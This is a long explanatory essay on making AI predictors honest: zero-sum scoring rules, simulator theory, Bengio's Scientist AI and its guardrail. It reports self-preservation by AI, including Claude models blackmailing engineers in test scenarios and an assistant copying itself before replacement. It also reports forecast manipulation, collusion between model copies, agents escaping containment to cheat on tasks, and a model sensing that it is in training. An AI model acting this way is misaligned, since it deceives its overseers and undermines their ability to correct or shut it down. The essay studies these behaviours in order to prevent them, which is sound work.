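Hudson keeps the scoring rule symmetric and adds a second predictor. Each predictor describes every action, the decision-maker picks one, and predictor i receives

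S_i = s(p_i,a , o) − (1/(n − 1)) · Σ s(p_j,a , o)

where a is the action taken, o is the outcome, n is the number of predictors and the sum runs over all the others. With two predictors, each one's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's. The scores always add up to zero.

If treatment 2 makes the outcome easier to predict, both predictors become more accurate by the same amount, and the gains cancel. Two honest predictors therefore have an expected score of zero whichever treatment the doctor chooses. Neither can change the other's report, so for any given treatment, each does best by reporting honestly.

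Subtraction alone would still allow both predictors to understate treatment 1 without being caught. Hudson therefore has the doctor believe the most favorable forecast for each action, which the December 2024 version of the paper calls an optimistic decision rule. Suppose both predictors report 20% for treatment 1. If one switches to the true 50%, the doctor chooses treatment 1, and the predictor that switched outscores the other by 0.223 on average. The shared understatement is therefore unstable, since either predictor can gain by correcting it.

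Hudson's main theorem generalizes this to any number of actions and outcomes, assuming that all the predictors know the true probabilities. It applies to equilibria, which are sets of forecasts where no predictor could raise its expected score by changing only its own forecast. In any equilibrium, every predictor has an expected score of zero. With two predictors, this follows because each can secure zero by copying the other.

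The proof then rules out two kinds of false forecast. Suppose first that a predictor overstates an action so much that it looks better than the best action really is. The doctor will then take an overstated action. Because the doctor uses only the most favorable forecast, a rival could forecast that action accurately without changing the doctor's choice. The rival would expect a score above zero, which contradicts the equilibrium. Now suppose no predictor overstates an action this much, but one understates the best action. A rival that forecasts the best action accurately will cause the doctor to choose it, and will again expect a score above zero. In every equilibrium, then, the doctor takes the best action and every predictor's forecast for it is correct.

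A doctor who does not want to discard the gloomier of two forecasts can average them instead. Hudson shows that this also works, provided the doctor's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition that anyone maximizing expected utility meets. With three or more predictors, averaging can fail because one honest predictor may not outweigh several that understate how well the best action would turn out.

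Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can give this guarantee. The AAAI version states the result more carefully. It allows an extra term that depends only on the rivals' forecasts, which a predictor cannot affect, and it requires the rule to work for any consistent ranking of outcomes. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in. Like the earlier results on scoring rules, this result applies to predictors that account for their own influence when maximizing their score.

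### Searching through many actions

Conditional forecasts leave room for manipulation if the actions are described vaguely. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. The forecast for a restaurant can then influence what the diner orders there, for instance by making them expect a poor lunch and settle for something cheap. Describing the actions in more detail fixes this, but each added detail multiplies the number of actions.

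In Hudson's procedure, the decision-maker splits the list of actions in half and asks the predictors what would happen if the search continued within each half. The decision-maker keeps the half with the better forecast and repeats this until one action remains. Ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 actions, and twenty for about a million. Because honest predictors expect to score zero at every later stage, they gain nothing by steering the search into either half. However, they have to predict how the rest of the search would go, which is harder than predicting what a single meal would be like.

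In principle, one comparison is enough. A separate predictor first names the action it expects the decision-maker to end up choosing, and the competing predictors then compare that action with all the others taken together.

### Forecasts for the rejected actions

Under the zero-sum rule, a predictor gains nothing by lying about an action that nobody takes, and usually loses nothing. The only restraint is that a rival could exploit a very bad forecast. If one predictor's forecast for treatment 2 were far enough off, the other could claim that treatment 2 gives slightly more than a 50% chance of recovery, get the doctor to choose it, and outscore the first despite exaggerating.

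This restraint still allows large errors. Under the logarithmic rule, forecasts for treatment 2 could lie anywhere between about 8% and 50% in equilibrium, although the true figure is 25%. In intensive care, where the rejected option is far worse than the chosen one, the forecast chance of survival without extra care could be anything from less than one in a million to 80%. The doctors would still make the right choice, but a hospital could not rely on the forecasts to measure how much the extra care helps.

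Hudson offers two ways to make honesty strictly best. The decision-maker could always pick an action on which the predictors disagree. This works for every action, but the slightest noise in the forecasts would then lead to an action unrelated to what the decision-maker wants. The more usable option is to choose at random among several acceptable actions. Under mild conditions on how the choice responds to the forecasts, this makes honesty strictly best for every action that has some chance of being chosen. Unlike in Chen's scheme, a hospital could randomize between two reasonable treatments without ever risking a lethal one, and it would not have to reweight the scores.

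Hudson intends this for developers who want to train an AI system on the predicted results of many possible actions but can carry out only one. If the forecasts about the other actions were misleading, the system would learn to propose whatever is easy to predict.

### The experiments

To test the idea, Hudson built a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with randomly generated preferences chose among the actions, favoring those whose forecast outcomes it preferred but giving each some chance. The predictors trained on cross-entropy loss, the negative of the logarithmic score. Hudson deliberately let the gradient run through the forecasts' effect on the choice, so that training would reward manipulation.

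The first experiment compared ordinary training with two zero-sum versions. In the "exact" version, the predictor competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. The other version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model. It trained each forecast while holding the other fixed.

Ordinary training produced the highest accuracy on the actions taken, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and from that point the decision-maker's utility stopped improving. The manipulation reinforced itself, because the worse the forecast for an action was, the more the predictor gained by keeping the decision-maker away from that action, and the less incentive it had to correct the forecast. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy and utility kept rising, and according to the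 AAAI version, the differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

In the second experiment, Hudson tried to train predictors that had already learned to manipulate to stop doing so. The baseline was removing the gradient through the decision-maker's choice, which is like training on historical data. The exact version did no better than this baseline. The dropout version reduced manipulation faster and further, and brought the decision-maker more utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over the baseline but not over the exact version.

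In the December 2024 version of the paper, Hudson speculated that dropout helped because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions during training. In the later version, Hudson instead suggests that small differences between the forecasts give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get its action chosen, which helps training progress after it has stalled. Neither version tests its explanation. Hudson did check that the main results held under several changes, including averaging the forecasts, using the Brier score and never taking actions of below-median utility.

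The exact version's result follows from how changing a forecast affects the expected score. The change makes the forecast more or less accurate, and it can alter which action the decision-maker takes. The second effect is proportional to the predictor's lead over its rival, so it is zero against an identical copy. Only the effect on accuracy remains, as it would with a stop-gradient. A developer who controls the gradient could therefore get much the same protection without a rival. Zero-sum scoring would be more valuable where no stop-gradient is available, as when a predictor searches for high-scoring reports or learns by reinforcement from real decisions. Hudson's experiments cover neither case.

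They also avoid a difficulty that arises when the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Suppose both predictors report 20% for treatment 1 and 25% for treatment 2. The theorem relies on one of them jumping to 50%. But gradient descent moves in small steps, and going from 20% to 21% would change neither the doctor's choice nor either predictor's score, so training might never correct the false forecast they share. In the main experiments, every action had some chance of being taken, so every forecast was sometimes tested.

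### Rivals that know different things

The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, the manipulation seen in the decision market can return. Suppose developer A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and developer B has an 80% chance. One predictor knows both figures, while its rival is right about B but gives A only 50%. If both report what they believe, the manager hires B and each predictor expects a score of zero.

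The better-informed predictor could instead claim 81% for A, which would lead an optimistic manager to hire A. That claim is 11 points too high, but the rival's is 20 points too low, so under the quadratic rule the better-informed predictor expects to win by 0.056. If the manager averages the forecasts, the predictor can gain even more by lying. It can report A's true 70% and put B at 39%, which makes A look slightly better than B, and expect to win by 0.08.

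A completely ignorant rival, one that always gave every outcome the same probability, would be no check on the other predictor. The rival's logarithmic score would be the same for every action, so subtracting it would leave the other predictor with exactly the incentive that Othman and Sandholm described.

Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as future work, and notes that differences between the dropout forecasts did not lead to dishonesty. But those differences were random variations within one network, which is unlike a case where one predictor knows much more than its rival about a particular option and can tell where the rival is weak.

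Using two copies of the same model would give both predictors the same knowledge, but the copies might not compete. They cannot both gain points by colluding, because one's gain is the other's loss, but they both score zero whenever their forecasts agree, even if the forecasts are false. The proof assumes that each predictor treats its rival's forecast as fixed when considering a change to its own. A model that recognized its rival as a copy might reason that the copy would make the same change, and then lying together would score as well as being honest together. If training had also produced an inner optimizer with its own preference between the treatments, the two copies could steer the doctor toward the preferred one without losing any points.

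## Learning from text written by agents

The predictors described so far learned from outcomes such as recoveries and bank runs. A general-purpose predictor would learn mostly from text, which people write to persuade, sell and deceive as well as to inform. To predict such text accurately, it has to learn how writers pursue their goals. Anyone who uses its predictions to generate new text may get goal-seeking behavior, even though training never rewarded the predictor for influencing anything.

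### From predicting words to taking actions

A next-word predictor takes text and outputs a probability for every word that could come next. During pretraining the text already exists, so these outputs cannot change it. To produce new text, a scaffold picks a word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and calls the predictor again. If another program runs any commands that appear in the text, the chosen words become actions.

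Suppose a company runs its ordering system this way, and the text includes a memo saying that the company will replace the assistant on Friday. In 1% of the stories and reports the predictor learned from, an assistant in this position copies itself to another computer. A forecast of 1% is accurate, and harmless if a person only reads it. But the scaffold will write and run the copying command in about one of every hundred runs. If each run has a hundred steps with this same chance at each, about 63% of runs will include the command at least once.

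*Simulators*, a 2022 Alignment Forum essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, describes this by distinguishing a simulator from its simulacra. The simulator is the trained model, which determines how a scene develops, much as a law of physics does. The simulacra are the characters and objects in the scene. Physics governs how people move without sharing their goals. Similarly, a language model can continue a smuggler's plan without sharing the smuggler's goals, and it will write the smuggler's arrest if the story calls for it.

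The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents that pursue any goal, with any level of skill up to the model's own. A model with a goal of its own would shift its probabilities toward continuations that served that goal, whichever character it was writing. Pretraining on existing text gives some protection against this, as training on old records did for the hospital's predictor.

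This protection does not extend to the characters a model simulates. *Simulators* endorses another writer's point that a model's outputs can amount to the actions of a dangerous agent even if the model doesn't care about their consequences. The distinction between model and character matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging whether the outputs are dangerous, because a new prompt can replace one character with another, but a goal in the model itself would persist across prompts.

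### When the likely author is an AI

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers how to get useful work out of a language model, assuming the model is only a predictor. The intended tasks are slightly beyond human ability, such as predicting what a long research project would produce in a counterfactual world. For example, a user might give the model the title page of an excellent AI safety paper dated 2040 and let it write the rest.

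The model must then predict who would have written such a paper. Suppose it starts with a 2% chance that the author is an AI. If human and AI authors are equally likely to reach the requested quality, the chance stays at 2%. But if one human paper in a thousand is that good, and one AI paper in ten, the chance rises to 67%. If only one human paper in 100,000 is that good, and still one AI paper in ten, the chance is above 99%.

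The predicted AI may be well behaved, but if the model predicts that some advanced AIs will be misaligned, some of the papers it generates will be what a misaligned AI would have written, perhaps with a deliberate flaw in a plan that looks helpful. A more accurate predictor would reproduce the flaw more faithfully. The paper warns more generally that asking for more means conditioning on something less likely, which adds risk.

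A user could instead condition on good news, such as a world where researchers have made AI safe, and read how they did it. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, this can do much better than hoping for good news, mainly if the model assigns a probability well below 50% to a malign superintelligent AI already existing. If such an AI probably exists, it may have produced the good news too. The model's estimate depends on its training data, which contains more text by and about AI systems every year.

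### Imitation, reinforcement learning or missing safety training

In the months before September 2026, AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated on goals nobody had set. That September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced such behavior to both main stages of training. In pretraining, models learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and they pick up those goals along with the patterns in the text. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for solving problems with checkable answers, completing tasks with software tools, and pleasing human raters or programs that predict those raters' scores.

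After training, such a system keeps behaving as though rewards were still coming. On this account, flattery comes from training on approval. Self-preservation could come from reward training, because staying in operation helps with almost any task, or from learning to imitate human writing, where survival is a constant theme. Bengio presents these explanations as hypotheses and expects the behavior to worsen as models become more capable.

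In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio gave a reason to think imitation matters. Some AI systems disobey instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. Bengio found this hard to explain as reward-seeking, whereas protecting others like oneself is very human. The September post weakens that argument by explaining collaboration as reward-seeking by agents whose goals overlap. An agent that needs a teammate to finish its task has a reason to keep the teammate running, even if it isn't imitating anyone.

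*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) treats self-preservation as a side effect of training a system to pursue goals competently and then giving it tools and enough awareness of its situation. It cites a possible explanation from the research group Palisade that doesn't require any imitation of people: reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding may teach models to work around obstacles, even when this means ignoring some of their instructions.

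*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, reached almost the opposite conclusion about why Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid shutdown. The researchers attributed the blackmail mostly to gaps in safety training, and less to bad habits carried over from training on other tasks or to accidental rewards in the training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless. Nearly all of the safety data had consisted of ordinary chats, while the scenarios had the model operating tools. The researchers argue that where safety training gave too little guidance, Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story.

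Several results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. Training on documents about the company's written principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, and behavior kept getting better during it. The researchers take this as evidence that reinforcement learning was not the source of the misbehavior.

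The quality of the safety examples also mattered. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations lowered the average rate across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well as the best of the larger sets.

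These experiments show that changing what a model expects of AI characters can change its behavior. They don't establish that bad stories caused the blackmail, because good stories might reduce it either way. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also includes exercises that reward harmless behavior, so the results don't show what happens when developers reward only success at tasks.

### Changing the pretraining text

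A more direct test is to change the text a model learns from at the start. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varying only the material about AI. One model saw ordinary web text. Another saw that text without the documents that mentioned AI or sinister nonhuman minds, which were about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two saw the ordinary text plus roughly 1% synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly (one model) or well (the other).

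The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effects would generalize. The rates at which the pretrained models chose the misaligned action, before any further training, were:

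| Pretraining text | Questions covered by the synthetic documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-back questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, but not on the held-back questions. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the rise might partly reflect less consistent answers. The comparison with the filtered model is more convincing, since removing text about AI lowered the rate on both sets. However, the filter also removed neutral and favorable descriptions of AI.

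Tice and colleagues also compared the pretrained models with versions trained further on conversations and preferred answers. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model's rate fell from 45% to 34%, while the model pretrained on examples of well-behaved AIs stayed at 9%. The model pretrained on extra examples of misbehavior did better than the ordinary model after this further training, possibly because early exposure to bad behavior makes that behavior easier to target later. Developers may not need to start from scratch, because adding the good examples in only the last 1% of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Adding them lowered scores on ordinary capability tests by an average of two percentage points.

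These models were small, and the researchers trained each version only once. A model's choice between two written options is also weak evidence of what it would do over a long task with real tools. The study supports imitation as one cause of misbehavior, but it does not test the other half of Bengio's diagnosis, because the later training included no reinforcement learning on reasoning problems or tool use. Testing that half would require rewarding copies of a single pretrained model only for completing tasks, then comparing them with the original on the same scenarios.

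### Recording who said what

Stories about good AIs change which character a language model predicts, whereas contextualization is meant to let people ask what is true without asking any character. To do this, Bengio's group plans to rewrite training text so that it distinguishes "source S claimed X" from "X is true", and to train the Scientist AI only on the rewritten data. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) calls this a "truthification pipeline" because it turns possibly false text into true statements.

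Bengio and colleagues use an example from the Flat Earth Society, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²." Contextualization turns this sentence into a record that the society's FAQ stated it in 2025, which is true even though the sentence is false. Training then introduces a hidden variable for whether the Earth really is accelerating upward, and the predictor must assign it a probability as part of explaining why the society wrote the sentence. A user can later ask for the same probability by putting the question in factual form.

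Only direct measurements, the results of running programs, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth is unknown take the factual form. Everything else, including claims in scientific papers, is recorded as something someone said. A greeting such as "Hello!" can also enter the data as the fact that a particular person said it.

Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with the claim that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat it, whereas a predictor trained on contextualized data would only learn more about the people who say it. When the interviewer from 80,000 Hours objected that current models generally reject conspiracy theories, Bengio agreed, except when they are playing the role of a believer. He thought mistakes and prejudices shared by most people were a better example of what ordinary models absorb.

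The flat-Earth example depends on the predictor having a good model of its sources as well as on the labels, because the labels don't determine how strongly each post counts as evidence. Suppose other evidence puts the odds of a flat Earth at one in a million, and the predictor treats each post as independent evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the Earth is flat. Twenty posts would multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, and raise the probability to 51%. If the predictor has instead learned that members of the society would write these posts whether or not the claim was true, even a million posts would leave the probability unchanged.

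Contextualization also leaves the predictor able to imitate agents. Bengio and colleagues note that anyone could turn an accurate Scientist AI into an ordinary next-word predictor by asking it how likely each possible next word is in a given author's text. They present this as evidence that the design loses no expressive power, but a scaffold could sample words from those probabilities and recreate the author's behavior. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting the public ask only factual questions, and none about how agents behave, because someone could otherwise ask what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

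### The Explainer and the Predictor

A claim may have many hidden causes besides its truth, and no computer can consider them all. The design therefore includes a trained model called the Explainer, which proposes a small set of hidden statements that might matter. A Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements. For a difficult question, the system can draw several such sets and average the Predictor's answers. It can also have the Predictor answer directly, which is faster but less reliable on unfamiliar questions.

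Suppose a blog post claims that a supplement lowers blood pressure, and the Predictor gave this a 20% chance before reading the post. The design requires the Explainer to propose the hidden statement that the supplement works. The Explainer might also propose that the author sells the supplement, which the Predictor gives a 50% chance. A seller would have a 90% chance of writing such a post whether or not the supplement worked. An independent author would have a 50% chance of writing it if the supplement worked and a 5% chance if it didn't. These figures imply a 27% chance that the supplement works.

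The rule doesn't require the Explainer to mention the author's motives. If the Explainer left them out and the Predictor treated the author as independent, the answer would be 71%. Every probability in that calculation could be right for an independent author, so checking the proposed statements one by one would not reveal the mistake.

Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the two parts the generator and the estimator, argue that the generator doesn't have to be trustworthy because a neutral estimator evaluates what it produces. This evaluation works for false statements but less well for omissions. Training should reduce omissions, because an Explainer that ignored sellers' motives would be less help to the Predictor in explaining what they write. How much is an empirical question.

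### Factual questions where few facts are verified

Proofs and program outputs can supply many verified facts, and scientists share a lot of measurements. But the data on history, politics or what people want consist almost entirely of claims. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system needs verified facts, mainly to teach the network how to express a property of the world. Users would then ask questions about people and politics in the same form.

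The network might learn that form to mean "informed people would agree with this" instead of "this is true." Examples from mathematics do little to separate the two meanings, because they nearly always give the same answer for a proven theorem. The answers differ when informed people are wrong. Suppose every surviving account of a battle copies one general's report that the other side attacked first. A predictor that has learned the intended meaning should remain unsure because the accounts share a source, while one that has learned the other meaning would be confident.

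Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor the intended meaning of statements because one fact about the world can explain claims by many authors in many languages. They call such facts a compressive explanation, since a theory that includes them can account for the data more briefly. Words also keep their meaning across uses, and a false reading should eventually conflict with measurements or other statements. This argument is persuasive when claims depend on facts that people can check, such as the shape of the Earth. It is less persuasive when fashion or loyalty explains most of what people write, because a description of what such people tend to say may then be the shorter explanation.

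When asked whether the method might fail in a field like psychology, Bengio replied that it would fail by giving uncertain answers, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. That failure would be safe, but the battle example shows how the method could instead be confidently wrong. Moral claims raise a further difficulty because philosophers disagree about whether they can be true or false. The method can record that someone called torture wrong, but Bengio and colleagues don't guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth.

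The paper says researchers need to validate these assumptions and suggests several tests. A tester could ask about the same claim in both forms, translate or paraphrase a question to see whether the answer changes, or check that the system never accepts two contradictory statements. A predictor that reported informed opinion could pass most of these tests, because informed opinion also stays the same when a question is translated and is usually consistent.

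A more revealing test would withhold known facts on subjects where most people are wrong. For example, developers could train the system on what people say about crime rates, leave out the official statistics, and then ask for the rates in factual form. Answers that repeated the public's mistakes would show that the factual form had not taken on its intended meaning. Uncertain answers would be consistent with Bengio's prediction.

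### Getting at what the predictor knows

This is part of a wider problem that AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. A network may contain information that its answers do not reveal. For example, a network trained on vibration measurements from bridges and on inspectors' verdicts might learn to recognize a kind of crack that inspectors can't see. When asked whether a bridge with such a crack is safe, it could answer from the vibrations or predict what the inspector would say. Both methods fit the training data where the inspectors were right, but only the second fits where they were wrong. The developers can't fix this with better labels, because they don't know about the cracks either.

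Under contextualization, the data would record that an inspector called the bridge safe, and the bridge's actual safety would be a hidden variable. The network could then fit the data without treating the verdict as the truth. Users would know how to ask about the hidden variable because it has a name in ordinary language, whereas in the standard version of the problem the hidden variables are unnamed and researchers have to search for them inside the network.

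Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) "is not fully resolved." The network may hold beliefs that no sentence expresses. An inner optimizer could also give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that it would then have to reveal its agency in its explanations or make many coordinated errors, and their safety theorem is meant to show that such errors are unlikely.

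In the 2025 talk, Bengio made a more limited claim about a predictor that sorts statements into true, false and unknown. With enough data and computing power, its worst error would be to label a statement "unknown" when it could have labeled it true or false. Its confident answers would therefore be reliable, and a cautious operator could block any action whose safety was unknown. Because future harm is neither certain nor impossible, the operator would ask whether the posterior probability of harm is below a threshold. That question has a definite answer, even if the system lacks the computing power to find it.

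But a confident answer is useful only if the question means what the operator thinks it means. If the system interprets "the bridge is safe" as "a competent inspector would approve the bridge", its confident answer can be correct in that sense and still wrong about the bridge. Bengio and colleagues include the intended meaning in their definition of an accurate predictor, but they support it with the same untested assumption about language, so the limited claim still depends on part of the problem it was meant to avoid.

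When an audience member asked which part of the program was most likely to prove difficult, Bengio said the meanings of hidden variables might drift. He suggested checking them against a normal language model's output. That could catch a variable whose meaning had become strange, but it would be a poor check for drift toward ordinary human opinion, because normal language models learn from the same opinions.

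### What LawZero has built

As of November 25, 2026, LawZero's research page listed no trained Scientist AI or measurements of one. The only experimental paper there tests existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. It finds that they can detect, often with perfect accuracy, when researchers disturb their internal activity, and discusses whether a model could use such signals to tell that it is in training. It doesn't test contextualization or the Explainer.

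The July 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no complete algorithm. Someone still has to write software to decide, across a huge collection of documents, who is making each claim and which few statements should take the factual form. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors in the verified facts would make little difference, but he did not cite an experiment.

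Bengio described two kinds of experiment that LawZero hopes to run. In the first, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. In the second, it would fine-tune a larger pretrained model on contextualized data with the new objective. Fine-tuning is much cheaper and would produce a more capable system, but the mathematical guarantees would no longer apply.

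In both cases the researchers want to measure whether deception decreases without a loss of capability. They have already run into a problem measuring capability. According to Bengio, most of the open-weight models they tried do worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks.

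## Training that ignores consequences, and the safety theorem built on it

LawZero's mathematical guarantees apply only to a predictor trained from scratch in a particular way, so they would not cover a fine-tuned language model. Bengio and colleagues describe this training method in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want to keep the effects of a predictor's answers out of its training, so that training cannot teach it to exaggerate the way reinforcement learning taught the hospital's predictor to. They then try to prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident.

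### What training may not reward

In consequence-invariant training, developers may not reward, penalize, rank or pick any version of the predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects have already happened or are only predicted or wanted. This restriction applies to the training objective, the rule that adjusts the network, and the choice of which checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) to use.

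A newspaper would break the rule if it kept the checkpoint whose published forecasts proved most accurate, because this is the kind of outer selection that Krueger and colleagues studied. It could instead compare the checkpoints on old cases.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazil player at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Throwing the game helps the player only if someone grades the prediction after the match, but consequence-invariant training uses only a fixed set of earlier records.

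The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. Training can include questions about how likely a run would be if the newspaper printed 90%, and can penalize answers that differ from the Bayesian posterior. It can't penalize an answer on the grounds that a run would be harmful or hard to predict. To allow the first kind of penalty without the second, Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the objective in two. One part trains the predictor's beliefs about the existing records and what caused them. The other trains forecasts based on those beliefs, with a stop-gradient so that errors in the forecasts cannot change the beliefs. They have not yet shown that this method meets their formal definition.

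The newspaper may train its next predictor on records that include the events that followed its earlier forecasts. Each training run ignores consequences, but repeated runs still form a retraining loop like the one that ended at 10% or 90%, depending on where it started.

### Swapping one future for another

Under the formal definition, training ignores consequences if swapping possible futures would not change how it goes. Suppose a fair coin toss next week will decide whether a town builds a bridge or a tunnel. Each possible world where the coin lands heads can be paired with one that has the same past but where it lands tails, and the two worlds differ in everything that follows from the toss. The prior gives both worlds the same probability. If training ignores what the town builds, swapping the two worlds in each pair should not change how it goes.

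Let σ be any exchange of this kind, one that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. If Q is a predictor, σQ is the predictor that answers a question about the bridge the way Q answers the matching question about the tunnel. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every σ,

ν(σQ_t | σQ_(t−1)) = ν(Q_t | Q_(t−1))

Here ν(Q_t | Q_(t−1)) is the probability that one training step turns predictor Q_(t−1) into predictor Q_t. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, must also be the same for Q and σQ.

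An objective that rewards predictors for making the bridge more likely fails this test. Suppose it ranks one of two equally accurate predictors higher because that predictor's answers make the bridge more likely. After the exchange, those answers make the tunnel more likely, so the objective ranks the other predictor higher. Bengio and colleagues offer this as an informal argument about typical violations, and they have not worked out exactly how the rule in words relates to the formal definition.

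The Bayesian posterior passes the test because it depends only on the prior and the recorded evidence, and the exchange changes neither. A predictor that answers 50% to every question passes too, so the definition doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Ordinary neural networks would probably not meet the definition exactly. An exchange can turn a short sentence into a complicated one, and a network may learn the short one sooner even if nobody rewards it for consequences. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and hard to check from a system's behavior, and say they may eventually want to relax it. They think developers can build an objective that is symmetric by definition. Even with such an objective, the network would still learn some sentences sooner than others.

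### Steering a number

The random number that moves up or down with its own forecast shows what the definition rules out. The number, z, starts at zero, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward step is correct once released. Exchanging up and down gives a mirror image of this world. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z)

At zero, the forecast must be 50%. To steer the number toward 10, a predictor would forecast 75% whenever the number was below 10, including at 5 and −5. But under the equation, a predictor that forecasts 75% at 5 must forecast 25% at −5, which pushes the number further from 10. So no consequence-invariant predictor can bring the number to 10 from every starting point.

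That protection does not extend to a target at zero. A predictor satisfies the equation everywhere if it forecasts 75% when the number is below zero, 25% when it is above zero and 50% when it is at zero. After 100 steps, the number would be within two of zero about 96% of the time, compared with 24% if every forecast were 50%. In an election where the exchange swaps two candidates, the corresponding target would be a tie.

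The mirror symmetry also allows a predictor to push the number away from zero in whichever direction it first moves, by forecasting a 75% chance of an upward step when the number is above zero and a 25% chance when it is below. This favors neither direction, but it makes each step more predictable and raises the expected quadratic score of a correct forecast from 0.5 to 0.625. The symmetry therefore does not rule out the preference for predictable outcomes that scoring rules can create. Training on fixed records keeps that preference out of the training signal, because nobody scores the released forecasts.

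In another version, the number moves around a circle, and a random draw after deployment sets its starting position. All positions are then equivalent, and a consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer toward any of them. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how many of the world's symmetries the predictor's questions can express. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyze it. It is hard to describe an exchange that would turn a world where people can shut an AI down into an equally probable one where they can't.

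### The guardrail rule

Even an honest predictor could cause harm by answering the wrong question, so the scaffold screens each answer before releasing it. The designers first name a harmful event, H. The scaffold then asks the predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer q, and how likely H is if it releases nothing. It withholds the answer when

logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | release nothing) ≥ α

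where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of a probability p, and α is a threshold the designers choose.

In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm. The middle row below assumes a 1% risk of harm without an answer. The other two rows are invented to show how the threshold treats rare and common harms.

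| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.2 in a million | 0.18 | Withhold |
| 1% | 30% | 3.75 | Withhold |
| 50% | 52% | 0.08 | Release |

The answer in the last row adds 100,000 times as much risk as the one in the first. Because the guardrail uses log-odds, it permits smaller increases in the probability of a rare catastrophe than in the probability of a harm that is already likely.

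Averaging over theories also makes the guardrail strict. Suppose the predictor gives two theories equal probability. Under one, releasing an answer raises the risk of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in a thousand, and under the other it has no effect. The average risk after release is about one in 2,000, a rise of 6.2 in log-odds, so the guardrail blocks the answer. If the predictor used only the harmless theory, the guardrail would allow it.

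These are causal questions, and *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online essay about the 2025 proposal, questions whether the Scientist AI could answer them, because observations alone can't settle what causes what. A commenter replied that an AI could assume that causes generally come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Bengio and colleagues include experimental measurements in the training records and assume that every future event works by the same mechanism as some past one. That seems reasonable for chemistry, but it is a stronger assumption about how people will react to the answers of an AI unlike any they have used before.

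The designers also have to choose H. Bengio and colleagues consider this very difficult, and say that a definition of harm that held up under optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because training does not optimize the predictor to avoid H. But training must include a minimum share of questions about whether releasing an answer would cause H, so that the guardrail learns to answer them.

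### What counts as a dangerous predictor

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so it fails if the predictor underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor by the harm that gets past the guardrail over the whole deployment. A predictor is dangerous if answering queries with the guardrail in place raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering any. They use the exact Bayesian posterior for both probabilities, not the predictor's approximation of it.

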